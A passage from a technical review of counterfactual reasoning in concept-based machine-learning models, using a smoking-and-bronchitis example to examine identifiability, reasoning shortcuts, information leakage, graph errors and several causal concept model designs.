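The dot-product condition means the two differences never point in opposing directions, so a shift in the noise moves the outcome in broadly the same direction. In one dimension, optimal transport matches ranks (*Transport for Conditional Sampling*, 2026).

If there is no hidden confounding, the densities are well behaved and the noise distribution is fixed, the data determine the mechanism and every counterfactual. Braun and colleagues show that the answers can depend on which noise distribution is chosen, as the last two rows of the table illustrate. Answers from triangular models do not depend on this choice. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, by contrast, describe the choice as "essentially arbitrary" and use uniform noise.

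An analyst could avoid the choice by transporting smokers' outcomes directly to non-smokers' outcomes. But with more than two levels of smoking, going from heavy to light to none may give a different result from going straight from heavy to none. *Transport for Conditional Sampling* cites a proof that only maps that pass through shared noise are consistent across interventions. However, chaining two such maps need not give a map that is monotone in the usual sense. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues prove monotonicity using a modified dot product and note that the ordinary version requires a further condition.

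The method computes answers with a neural network trained to move noise gradually into data. Running the network backwards performs abduction, and running it forwards with new causes performs prediction. The test used ellipses, each with two hidden size parameters, and the task was to generate the rest of an ellipse from one point at a known angle. When the angles were random, an earlier invertible network had an average error of 607%, against 0.76% for the new method. A version of the new method without optimal transport also did well, at 2.30%, although no theorem guarantees its answers. The true mechanism in this test multiplies each hidden parameter by a positive number, which never reverses the order of cases on either coordinate, so the result does not show how the method performs when that order changes.

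### Mechanisms that change direction

In some physical systems, the direction of the noise's effect depends on the causes. The same slight shove may push an object left or right, depending on where a robot is touching it. In *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*, Tan, Chen and Du (2026) allow this while keeping the triangular order and invertibility. In place of monotonicity, they assume that the relabelling of the noise between the true model and any other model that fits the data is the same for all values of the causes. They prove that this is equivalent to exogenous isomorphism, so the models agree on every counterfactual.

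This identifies what must be ruled out but not how to do so. The condition is about all models that fit the data, so the data cannot confirm it. Read literally, it can hardly ever hold, because in any invertible model with continuous noise, the ranks of the noise can be reversed at some values of the causes without changing the data. Tan and colleagues themselves give an example with noise that is symmetric around zero. In one model the outcome equals the noise, and in the other the sign of the noise is flipped when the cause is negative. The condition can hold only if another assumption already excludes such reversals.

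Their network learns a direction for each set of causes. On simulated data with abrupt reversals, its mean squared error was 0.16, against about 0.73 for methods without this feature, and it found the right direction about 98% of the time. Data alone do not generally reveal the direction, so this success must depend partly on the form of the network, the training penalties or how the experimenters generated the data. In a simulated door-opening task, the network predicted success or failure more consistently than the two comparison networks retrained alongside it. In a pushing task with fewer reversals, simpler models did as well or better.

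### Testing an assumed mechanism

Braun and colleagues show that extra measurements can sometimes refute a mechanism. They need a variable that carries information about the noise but does not affect the outcome directly. Suppose that doctors measured the patients' lungs in childhood, and that smoking is independent of U among people with the same childhood result. The test then has three steps:

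1. Choose a candidate mechanism and use it to infer every patient's noise.
2. Group patients by childhood result.
3. Check whether the inferred noise has the same distribution among smokers and non-smokers in each group.

If people with small lungs in childhood have weak lungs as adults whether or not they smoke, a rank-preserving mechanism can pass. A mechanism that reverses ranks for non-smokers will assign these people low noise values if they smoke and high ones if they don't, so it will fail.

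A mechanism may also fail because a supporting assumption is false, such as the assumption that the childhood result has no direct effect. Passing does not prove that a mechanism is correct, because other mechanisms may pass too. Fewer wrong mechanisms pass when outcomes vary more between groups.

Braun and colleagues applied the test to a randomised trial of HIV drugs, with counts of two types of immune cell as the outcome. The test clearly rejected a mechanism that reflected the outcomes, but it could not separate the triangular mechanism from optimal transport. Anyone estimating an individual patient's counterfactual cell counts still has to choose between those two.

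### Which concepts do these results cover?

The scalar theorem suits concepts that are themselves quantities, such as lung function or joint-space width, but not the scores a CBM gives to yes-or-no concepts. A score of 0.9 for bronchitis measures the model's confidence, so keeping the patient's rank among such scores preserves that confidence and does not show how ill she would have been.

The results for vectors also apply to concept embeddings, which represent a concept by a list of numbers. But an embedding's coordinates usually have no natural order or scale, so it is hard to justify either a triangular order or a measure of squared distance.

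De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues intend their work mainly for image generation. They edited chest X-rays by changing sex, race, age or disease, and improved on earlier methods in several checks, though they warn that such checks do not establish causal validity. Even a perfect image generator would only show how the patient's scan would look given values of S and B, so someone must first decide whether she would have had bronchitis as a non-smoker.

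We can't make that decision by assuming an invertible mechanism. Such a mechanism matches noise values one-to-one with "ill" and "healthy", so the noise must have exactly two values. If the noise is independent of smoking and the same value produces illness in both groups, smokers and non-smokers must have the same rate of bronchitis. If the value that produces illness can differ between the groups, the rates can be 60% and 40%, but not 60% and 20%. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues suggest that an invertible approximation might help to answer whether a patient who recovered would have done so without treatment, but no invertible mechanism fits yes-or-no outcomes with rates like these.

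Making the concept continuous artificially does not help either. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues recommend adding a little random noise to data that lack a smooth density. If someone did this to B, the patient's rank among ill smokers would depend only on the random number. Matching ranks would then make her ill as a non-smoker in one draw out of three. This reproduces mechanism 1's answer of 1/3 without adding any evidence for it.

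A real measurement of severity would help more. Suppose doctors diagnose bronchitis when severity passes a fixed threshold, which 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers exceed. If smoking preserves patients' severity ranks, the most severe 20% of smokers would still have had bronchitis without smoking, and the other smokers with bronchitis would have been healthy. If smoking reverses the ranks, every smoker with bronchitis would have been healthy without smoking, as under mechanism 2.

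## What does learning the concepts from raw input add to the requirements?

The bounds and theorems so far assume that smoking, bronchitis and lung function are recorded in the data. A concept-based model has to learn the concepts from scans, so its counterfactual answers depend on further conditions. The learned concepts must mean what their names suggest, and the numbers that represent them must not carry other information. The graph between the concepts must be correct, with no common cause missing. If the concepts leave out information relevant to the label, the model must handle it the way an SCM handles noise.

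### Concepts with the wrong meaning

A model can predict every label correctly while its concepts mean something other than intended, a failure called a reasoning shortcut. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driving model that confuses pedestrians with red lights. This does no harm as long as the car has to stop for both.

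Their main example uses images of two handwritten digits, and the label is whether the sum is odd or even. Suppose a model contains the rule for adding the digits but is trained without their true values. It could read every odd digit as 1 and every even digit as 0 and still get every label right. For images of a 4 and a 3, a user might ask what the sum would have been if the first digit had been 7. Because the model reads the 3 as 1, it would add 7 and 1 and return 8 instead of 10.

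Most CBMs also learn the step from concepts to label, which allows many more shortcuts. With digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns it. Some of these go unnoticed until somebody edits a concept. For example, a model may have to predict whether the sum of two digits is even or odd. If no training pair has an even digit followed by an odd one, the model can label every training pair correctly by reducing each digit to 1 for odd or 0 for even and subtracting the second from the first. For a 7 and a 3, it correctly predicts an even sum. If a user changes the 7 to a 4, the subtraction gives −1, which never occurred in training, and the model gets the label wrong.

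Bortolotti and colleagues trained a CBM on data with this gap. The table shows how accurately the model predicted the label, measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Extra information in training | Familiar kinds of pair | Even digit, then odd |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| True digits as practice for the label predictor | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| True digits for each image | 0.97 | 0.40 |
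| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

They also prove a condition under which shortcuts cannot occur. Their theorem assumes that the input reveals every concept unambiguously, that the concepts determine the label, and that the label predictor gains no confidence from hedging between concept values that lead to different labels. Under these assumptions, one can count the combinations of concepts and rules that fit the training labels. If they all match the true combination, apart from the order of the concepts and the names of their values, any model that fits the data perfectly has the intended concepts. Predicting the sum of two digits meets this condition, but predicting only whether the sum is odd does not.

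The smoking example falls outside the theorem because bronchitis does not make shortness of breath certain. A model that learns only from shortness of breath could end up with two units that both respond to inflammation. Suppose a developer names one "bronchitis" and the other "smoker", because the second is active more often in smokers. In the model's data, the "smokers" are then exactly the people with "bronchitis". The bounds for the patient shrink to a single value, implying that she would certainly have been healthy as a non-smoker, but only because the model measures inflammation twice.

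Correct labels for every concept would prevent this particular mistake.

### Concepts that carry other information

A concept with the right meaning can still bring other information along. A CBM usually passes the label predictor a score between 0 and 1, and the exact score can vary with things other than the concept. This is leakage, and Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms. Let Ĉᵢ be the representation of concept Cᵢ, and let I(V; W) be the mutual information between V and W, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Then:

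- task leakage means that I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), so the representation is more informative about the label than the concept is;
- inter-concept leakage means that I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), so it is more informative about another concept.

Take a CBM whose only concept is smoking, and suppose its encoder gives these scores:

| Patient | Score for "smoker" |
|---|---|
| Smoker with bronchitis | 0.99 |
| Smoker without bronchitis | 0.90 |
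| Non-smoker with bronchitis | 0.10 |
| Non-smoker without bronchitis | 0.01 |

All the scores are on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. The label predictor can also infer from the score who has bronchitis, which it needs to do because bronchitis is what causes shortness of breath.

When a user changes the patient from smoker to non-smoker, the edit needs a score that represents "non-smoker". A common convention, which goes back to Koh and colleagues, uses the 5th percentile of the training scores for an absent concept and the 95th for a present one. If half the patients smoke, the 5th percentile is 0.01, the score of a non-smoker without bronchitis. The edit therefore removes her bronchitis along with her smoking, and the predicted probability of shortness of breath falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Changing a healthy non-smoker to a smoker sets the score to 0.99, which also gives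 that person bronchitis. Both results follow from the percentile convention. Under mechanism 1, by contrast, a third of ill smokers would have been ill anyway, and only half of healthy non-smokers would have become ill as smokers.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. It rewards each representation for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for containing anything else. Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds such a penalty, known as an information bottleneck. With Zⱼ for the representation of concept Cⱼ, the aim is:

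I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0

Once the value of the concept is known, the input should provide no further information about the representation. To approximate this, training penalizes the difference between each representation and a prediction of it from the true concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the representation towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The label predictor then receives nearly the same value for all smokers, and an edit replaces one standard value with the other.

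Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by leaving some attributes out of the concept list and testing how much the representations reduced uncertainty about them, beyond what the concepts explained. In two datasets of simple objects, the reduction was 28.1% and 18.1% for a plain CBM and 0.0% in both for their model with the strongest penalty. The penalty reduced leakage much less on photographs, from 3.8% to 2.4% for the birds and from 18.5% to 17.6% for CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday images.

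The penalty can also reduce label accuracy, which fell from about 100% to 25% and 30% on the simple objects and from 77.6% to 73.5% on the birds. Almudévar and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, because the lost accuracy had depended on information outside the concepts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies a similar remedy and reports that accuracy rises steadily as users correct more concepts.

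A representation without leakage makes an edit precise, but it contains nothing about the patient except whether she smokes. Abduction also requires her vulnerability to bronchitis, so the model must store that elsewhere.

### Wrong edges in the concept graph

A model also needs a graph to pass an edit from one concept to another. De Felice and colleagues built theirs automatically, starting with a search algorithm that proposed links from the data and left their direction open where the data could not determine it. A large language model with access to relevant documents then chose a direction or removed the link, and they used the most frequent of ten answers. They tested the procedure on five networks with known graphs, sampling 10,000 cases from each. The table gives the number of incorrect edges. "Flat CBM" is the plain design.

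| Network | True edges | Flat CBM | After search | After language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (proteins in cells) | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Insurance | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Hailfinder (weather) | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

A flat CBM can have more edge errors than the true graph has edges, because it omits the true edges between concepts and adds false edges to the label. The language model helped a great deal on Sachs but not on Hailfinder, where the final graph still had one error for every three true edges.

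Label accuracy was similar whether the model used the learned graph or the true one. De Felice and colleagues take this as support for the learned graphs, but it also means that label accuracy can be good even when the graph has a wrong edge.

A single reversed edge is enough to spoil the patient's answer. If half the population smokes, 40% of people have bronchitis. Smokers make up 75% of those with bronchitis and a third of those without. A model with the arrow from B to S can reproduce all these figures by drawing bronchitis first and then smoking at the matching rate. Its answers to causal questions are quite different:

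| Question | Correct arrow, S to B | Reversed arrow, B to S |
|---|---|---|
| How common would bronchitis be if nobody smoked? | 20% | 40% |
| How likely is it that she would have had bronchitis if she had never smoked? | 0 to 1/3 | 1 |
| How likely is it that she would have smoked if she had not had bronchitis? | 1 | 1/9 to 4/9 |

In the reversed model, setting S to 0 cuts the only arrow into S and leaves bronchitis unchanged. The model also implies that preventing her bronchitis would probably have stopped her smoking. A trial could expose this error, because making people stop smoking would lower the rate of bronchitis to 20%, whereas the reversed model predicts that it would stay at 40%.

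### A missing common cause

A graph can have every arrow between the concepts right and still lack a variable that affects two of them. Suppose 80% of people in dusty jobs get bronchitis, nobody else does, and smoking has no effect. Three quarters of smokers and a quarter of non-smokers work in dusty jobs. A survey then finds bronchitis in 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, the same rates as before. The patient would have had bronchitis whether or not she smoked, so the correct answer is 1. A model with only S and B and no common cause gives an answer between 0 and 1/3.

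Work on concept-based models often assumes that this problem does not arise. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) uses only SCMs in which each noise variable affects a single observed variable. De Felice and colleagues leave hidden common causes to future work. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) points out that nearly all work on generating counterfactual images with neural SCMs assumes there are no hidden common causes, and that ordinary observational data cannot test this assumption. It therefore presents its images as counterfactuals relative to the chosen mechanism and does not claim to show what would really have happened.

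When concepts are learned from raw input, a hidden cause can bias the model in another way, by affecting both the input and the concept labels. For example, a hospital might have an old scanner that leaves a faint band on its images, and radiologists who diagnose bronchitis more readily than those elsewhere. An encoder trained on their labels may learn to treat the band as a sign of bronchitis. Abduction would then start from the false premise that some patients had bronchitis when they did not.

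Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, model this situation. In the bird data, 112 of 312 concepts were easier to predict from the photograph than from the species, which they attribute to noise or to hidden causes of this kind. In their simulations, the resulting bias did not shrink with more data. They replace each concept label with its average among cases with the same task label and train the encoder on those averages, which removes the bias if the task label is independent of the hidden cause.

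The method is reasonable for explaining how species differ, but it suits the patient's question poorly because averaging over everyone who is short of breath discards what distinguishes her from the others. Bahadori and Heckerman also assume that the label causes the concepts, whereas shortness of breath results from bronchitis.

### Concepts that leave something out

Concepts are sufficient for the label if the input adds no information about the label once the concepts are known, or I(Y; X | C) = 0. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists rarely meet this condition and that models should be allowed some leakage to compensate. In a bird classification task with only 22 concepts, a CBM trained to avoid leakage identified 47.6% of species correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled numbers in its bottleneck reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about as well.

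The additional numbers form a residual, which carries information the label predictor needs beyond the concepts. A residual can be harmless for counterfactuals. If asthma also causes shortness of breath, is missing from the concept list and is unrelated to smoking or bronchitis, a residual that records only asthma acts as the label's noise. It should stay fixed when a user edits smoking or bronchitis.

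But nothing guarantees that the residual records only asthma. If it also records inflammation, then setting bronchitis to 0 gives the label predictor an input describing a patient with inflamed lungs and no bronchitis. The training data contains no such patient, so the output could be anything.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the residual contains all the missing information about the label and each concept's own information stays in its own part of the representation. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that even when the second condition holds exactly and the first almost exactly, replacing a wrong concept value with the true one can increase the error by any amount. This can happen because the label predictor learned from predicted concepts, including wrong ones, paired with their residuals,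 and an edit changes the concepts but not the residual.

The same effect appeared on the bird data, using sets of 50 concepts. The models were trained to predict well once all the concepts had been corrected, yet in 91.2% of the orders in which a user might correct them, the error at some point rose above its starting level. Adding a second penalty, on each harmful step, reduced this share to 51.4%. The new values in these tests were true, whereas a counterfactual edit supplies a value that contradicts the input, which is likely to produce even less familiar pairs.

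*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) tests whether a model relies on its residual by giving it deliberately wrong concept values. If the concepts are sufficient for the task, accuracy should fall to near chance, and a model that does better must be taking information from the residual. Two methods that performed similarly on bird data with correct values performed very differently with wrong ones.

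### Noise computed from the scan

Some models explicitly treat the remaining information as noise. De Felice and colleagues compute an embedding from the input for each concept and use it as that concept's noise variable. When they removed concepts from the Asia network, the accuracy of a plain CBM with a linear label predictor fell from 71.2% to 56.0%, while their model stayed at 70.8%. They explain that the noise variables carry the missing information from the input.

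This helps prediction but can undermine abduction. In an SCM without hidden common causes, the noise term for bronchitis is independent of smoking. But the scan is an effect of both smoking and bronchitis, so an embedding computed from it can contain information about either.

Let E be an embedding that records whether the patient's scan shows inflammation. Because inflammation occurs in exactly the patients with bronchitis, the function B := E predicts bronchitis perfectly without using S. When a user sets S to 0 and keeps E fixed, the patient still has bronchitis, so the answer is 1, well outside the range from 0 to 1/3. More training data would not help, because the model has correctly learned that every non-smoker with an inflamed scan has bronchitis. E is also a poor substitute for noise because it varies with S, and equals 1 for 60% of smokers but only 20% of non-smokers.

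Proper abduction uses the patient's smoking as well as her bronchitis. *Modeling Causal Mechanisms with Diffusion Models for Interventional and Counterfactual Queries* (Chao, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2023) similarly encodes each variable together with its causes, and its guarantees for counterfactuals assume that the encoding is independent of those causes. If the noise depends on a cause, abduction cannot separate the effects of the two (*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, 2023). The training objective of De Felice and colleagues rewards accurate concepts and contains no term for this independence.

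A model designed to keep its noise independent of the causes may not fully succeed. The chest X-ray model draws its noise independently of the causes during training, but the noise it infers from real X-rays still predicts those causes better than chance. The inferred noise predicted them even better before the model was specialised for the task.

Another approach lets the residual change with the concepts. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe both with one joint bell-shaped distribution. When a user sets the concepts to new values c, the average of the residual moves from μ_r to:

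μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (c − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the concepts' previous average, Σ_cc contains the covariances among the concepts, and Σ_rc contains those between the residual and the concepts. The residual takes the value expected given those concept values, which avoids many of the unfamiliar pairs.

However, the formula uses correlations, which don't show which variable causes the other. Suppose the residual records both inflammation and dusty work. If a user sets bronchitis to 0, the formula lowers both. That is sensible if the user is correcting a misread scan, since a patient without bronchitis is less likely to work in dust. But if the user wants to know what would have happened if this patient had not had bronchitis, only the inflammation should change, because she would still have had the same job.

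## How do causal concept models compute an answer?

A causal concept model passes an edit along a graph, so that changing one concept can change others. To compute what would have happened to a particular patient, it must also infer her noise, the unobserved factors that affected her, from what did happen. This step is called abduction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), which is about models that predict the results of actions, calls answers without well-calibrated probabilities for the noise "conditional generation with causal language attached".

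The table compares four concept-based designs: causal concept graph models (Causal CGMs) from Dominici and colleagues, C²BM from De Felice and colleagues, the causal neural probabilistic circuit (CNPC) from Chen and Zhao, and CCW-Net from Rountree and colleagues.

| Model | Source of the noise | What an edit changes | What its designers claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal CGM | The input | Everything downstream in a learned graph | How the model reasons |
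| C²BM | The input | Everything downstream in a graph meant to match the world | Reliable interventions |
| CNPC | None | Other concepts, through a blend of two predictions | Better labels after a correction |
| CCW-Net | A fresh random draw, during training | One concept | How the model reasons |

### Causal concept graph models

Dominici's CF-CBM searches for a change that produces a different label. A Causal CGM instead computes the effects of a change the user chooses. It treats the label as another concept, and any concept may help predict any other.

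Learning all these links at once would create loops, with smoking predicting bronchitis and bronchitis predicting smoking. Dominici and colleagues avoid them by giving the model two layers of the same concepts. During training, a scan x passes through three stages:

1. An encoder turns x into two lists of numbers for each concept j, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent". Together, the two lists serve as the concept's noise, u.
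2. The first layer predicts each concept from its own u, much as a plain CBM would. These predictions are called copies.
3. The second layer predicts each concept again, using the copies of the other concepts.

Writing v′ for a copy and v for a final prediction, the last stage is:

e_j = v′_j c⁺_j + (1 − v′_j) c⁻_j

v_i = f_i(a_i1 e_1, …, a_ik e_k)

The copy v′_j chooses between the two lists, and a_ij is the learned strength of the arrow from concept j to concept i. Training rewards both layers for matching the true labels. A threshold removes weak arrows, and a penalty discourages loops:

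Tr[(I + (β/k) A·A)^k] − k

Here A·A contains the squared arrow strengths, I is the identity matrix, k is the number of concepts and β is a scaling constant. Tr adds up the diagonal entries, which grow whenever a path of arrows returns to its starting point. The penalty is therefore 0 only for a graph without loops. If a loop remains after training, the model deletes its weakest arrow.

After training, the copies are no longer needed. The model predicts the concepts at the top of the graph from their own noise, then the concepts below them, and so on. To edit a concept, the model sets its value, removes the arrows into it and recomputes everything below it.

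The direction of the arrows has little to do with real-world causes. The arrow from smoking (S) to bronchitis (B) starts with a strength equal to the conditional entropy H(B | S), the uncertainty about bronchitis that remains once smoking is known. Dominici and colleagues chose this measure because it differs between the two directions. But the difference, H(B | S) − H(S | B), always equals H(B) − H(S), so it depends only on how evenly each concept divides the population. If half the population smokes, the arrow from S to B starts at 0.85 bits and the reverse arrow at 0.88, regardless of which causes the other.

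Training then adjusts the arrows to improve the model's predictions. In images of simple shapes, the experimenters made an object's size depend on its shape, but the learned graph had an arrow from size to shape. The model's accuracy was 99.4%, the same as with the correct graph. However, changing the shape in the learned model would not change the size.

### Abduction from the input alone

Dominici and colleagues describe abduction as finding noise consistent with the observed values of the concepts in the question, but their formula, p(u_j | x), conditions only on the input x. Because the encoder is deterministic, this step repeats the first stage of an ordinary prediction.

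If the model reads the scan correctly, its noise will reproduce the observed concepts anyway. The gap appears when the model makes a mistake. Suppose it misses the patient's bronchitis, but her doctor knows about it from another test. The formula can't take that fact as an input. If the doctor sets S to its real value, 1, the model will still predict that she is healthy, although she smoked and became ill.

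The encoder also returns a single value for the noise, whereas abduction normally leaves a range. According to *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025), noise variables that were independent before abduction may also become dependent afterwards. For example, if a scan shows inflammation and nobody recorded whether the patient smokes, she is either a smoker with U below 0.6 or a non-smoker with U below 0.2, so her vulnerability and her reasons for smoking are now linked. One fixed list of numbers per concept cannot represent this link.

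The encoder's output does not include all of the noise. The final layer of a Causal CGM outputs a probability, so if it gives 0.2 for bronchitis, whether this patient has bronchitis must depend on something the model does not represent. Mechanisms 1 and 2 differ in this respect.

The network also differs from the definition, in which bronchitis depends on its causes and its own noise. In the network's formula, f_B receives only the lists for bronchitis's causes. When a user sets S to 0, f_B receives c⁻_S, the "non-smoker" list computed from this patient's scan.

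Training tends to make that list encode inflammation, because inflammation helps predict bronchitis among non-smokers. The patient can then still have bronchitis after the edit, for the same reason as with the inflammation embedding E in the previous section.

### "What if I would wear lipstick?"

Dominici and colleagues illustrate their counterfactuals with a photograph from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "attractive". The model describes the person as smiling, not attractive, and wearing neither lipstick nor heavy makeup. They then ask, "What if I would wear lipstick?" Setting lipstick to present also switches on "attractive" and "heavy makeup". Adding a separate "makeup" attribute switches on "big lips" and "female model" as well.

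The answer depends on which version of the model one asks. The experimenters extracted logical rules from two versions, one that learned its own graph and one that received a graph from a causal search algorithm:

| Attribute | Rule with the graph from the search algorithm | Rule with the learned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive | If wearing lipstick | If wearing heavy makeup |
| Heavy makeup | If wearing lipstick and either attractive or oval-faced | If smiling and high-cheeked |
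| Wearing lipstick | From its own noise | If attractive |

The published answer fits the middle column. In the last column, lipstick is a consequence of being attractive, so setting it would change neither of the other two attributes. The middle column is still only a rough guide to a single case, because the noise can override the rules for a particular photograph. The column's full set of rules would also have given this person an oval face, but the model did not.

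Dominici and colleagues acknowledge that training on the same data can produce different graphs. They consider this irrelevant to their aim of showing how a model reaches its decisions. There is no single correct way for a network to reach them, and a developer can inspect several trained models and keep the fairest. They say that the graph need not match the world, and that a match may be undesirable if the world is biased.

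This position is consistent, and it makes the lipstick answer a correct statement about one trained model. But a person who asks what would happen if she wore lipstick is asking about her face or how people would see her, while the answer lists the attributes the model would assign.

The training objective can include an optional term that rewards the model when switching a concept has a large effect on other variables. The main experiments used this term. On the simple shapes, it raised the average effect from 6.9 to 17.5 percentage points, while accuracy stayed at about 99.5%. Each figure can accurately describe the model that produced it, but neither can serve as an estimate of an effect in the world, because the developer can raise it by changing a setting.

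The appendix also uses the model to calculate the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). Dominici and colleagues recognise that the data give an interval for PNS rather than a single value, but their charts show only its upper end, which can be misleading. If half of smokers and half of non-smokers had bronchitis, the upper end would be 0.5, although smoking might make no difference to anyone.

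### C²BM: a mechanism for each patient

C²BM also computes its noise from the input, but uses it differently. Each concept below the top of the graph is a weighted sum of its direct causes, and a second network sets the weights separately for each case:

V_i = Σ_j θ_ij V_j

θ_i = r_i(U_i), where U_i = g(X)_i

The encoder g produces the noise U_i, and the network r_i turns it into the mechanism's weights. A network like r_i, which sets the weights of another, is called a hypernetwork. A doctor can read the mechanism for any one patient as a weighted sum. The weights vary across patients, so the model can also represent nonlinear relationships.

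In the smoking example, bronchitis has a single cause. The formula has no constant term, so if S is coded as 0 for non-smokers, setting it to 0 would make B equal 0 for everyone. One can avoid this by giving each state of S its own weight:

B = θ₁ if the patient smokes, and θ₀ if she does not.

The hypernetwork then gives each patient a pair of numbers that shows whether she would be ill if she smoked and if she did not. A pair (1, 1) means she is ill either way, (1, 0) means smoking harms her, (0, 1) means it protects her, and (0, 0) means she is healthy either way. These are the four patient types whose shares the data only partly determine.

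Training checks only one number in each patient's pair against the observed outcome, θ₁ for smokers and θ₀ for non-smokers. A smoker's θ₀ must come from non-smokers whose scans resemble hers. If scans show inflammation in exactly the patients with bronchitis and do not otherwise reveal who smokes, the best fit gives (1, 1) to everyone with an inflamed scan and (0, 0) to everyone else. In this model smoking harms nobody, but the rates of 60% and 20% imply that it harms at least 40% of the population.

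The same fit would also get an intervention wrong. In a population where half the people smoke, the model would predict that 40% would have bronchitis if nobody smoked, instead of the correct 20%. De Felice and colleagues aim for reliable interventions without claiming to identify the true mechanisms, but even that requires noise that does not include the effects of smoking.

C²BM can provably approximate any function, whatever its causal graph, so a restrictive graph need not make its predictions less accurate. But accurate predictions therefore provide little evidence that the graph is correct, because the noise can carry any information the arrows leave out.

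De Felice and colleagues list counterfactual queries as future work. A user can already edit a concept for a given scan and see the result, but the designers do not present that result as what would have happened to the patient.

### The causal circuit

Chen and Zhao take the graph as given and fit a table of probabilities for each concept. They then compile the graph and the tables into a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that computes probabilities exactly. For smoking and bronchitis alone, the circuit evaluates this sum:

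F = Σ_s Σ_b φ(s) φ(b | s) λ(s) λ(b)

The φ terms are the fitted probabilities, and each λ term is either 1 or 0. Setting the λ terms for S=1 and B=1 to 1 and the others to 0 gives the probability that a patient smokes and has bronchitis. The intervention do(S=0) replaces φ(s) with 1, because smoking no longer depends on its usual causes. Setting only the λ terms for S=0 and B=1 to 1 then gives the probability of bronchitis under the intervention, which is φ(B=1 | S=0), or 0.2.

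Once the circuit is built, each query takes time proportional to the circuit's size, which can be exponential in the worst case.

The figure of 0.2 ignores the patient's scan, so Chen and Zhao blend the circuit's distribution with the encoder's prediction. The formula is a product of experts:

P(c | X) ∝ P_encoder(c | X)^(1−α) × P_circuit(c)^α

P_encoder is the encoder's prediction after the user has overwritten S, and P_circuit is the circuit's distribution after the intervention. α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the circuit gets. The combined distribution minimises a weighted sum of its divergences from P_encoder and P_circuit.

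Suppose the encoder gives the patient a 99% probability of bronchitis and the user sets S to 0. The answer depends heavily on α:

| α | Probability of bronchitis |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.20 |

When Chen and Zhao varied α on ordinary test images, label accuracy was highest at 0.3. For images that differed from the training data, they set α to 0.9 because the encoder was less reliable. Both choices are sensible for correcting a misread concept. For the patient's question, these α values would give 0.94 and 0.31.

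The second number is close to mechanism 1's answer of 1/3, but only by coincidence. If the encoder had given bronchitis a probability of 0.9, the blend would give 0.26, and if the encoder had given it a probability of 1, the blend would give 1 for any α below 1. Abduction would instead use the bronchitis as evidence of her vulnerability.

### What the circuit would need for counterfactuals

To answer counterfactual queries, the circuit would need the mechanisms, which Chen and Zhao leave unspecified. One way to supply them is to add a variable R for the patient's type, with the four shares a, 0.6 − a, 0.2 − a and 0.2 + a. The type and smoking together determine bronchitis. The circuit also needs a second copy of smoking and bronchitis for the imagined case, marked with a star and sharing the same R:

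F = Σ φ(r) φ(s) [b = r(s)] [b* = r(s*)] λ(s) λ(b) λ(s*) λ(b*)

The sum runs over all values of r, s, b, s* and b*. The term r(s) is the outcome for type r when smoking is s, and a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The patient's question now takes two evaluations:

1. Turn on S=1 and B=1 for what happened, and S*=0 and B*=1 for what might have happened. Only patients who are ill either way fit all four values, so the result is φ(S=1) × a.
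2. Turn on both values of B* and leave the rest unchanged. Patients harmed by smoking now count too, and the result is φ(S=1) × 0.6.

Dividing the first result by the second gives a/0.6. The data only narrow a to between 0 and 0.2, so the user still has to supply its value. A careful user could run the circuit with a = 0 and again with a = 0.2, then report the range from 0 to 1/3.

*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* argues that probabilistic models other than SCMs can also answer counterfactual queries. They would still need to specify how the actual and imagined outcomes are related, as *a* does in this example.

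### CCW-Net: counterfactuals as training material

CCW-Net (Causal Concept Wrapper Network) adds concepts to an already trained network. It represents each concept as a vector whose length shows whether the concept is present and whose direction shows how it appears. In one test, the task was to steer an aircraft following another, and the concepts were "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive".

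Rountree and colleagues use the term "counterfactual" for the concept vectors that they swap in during training. Let M_j be the vector for concept j in a given case and c_j its true label, 1 or 0. To obtain a vector for the opposite label, they draw one at random from a network called a flow:

M̃_j ~ F(· | 1 − c_j, X)

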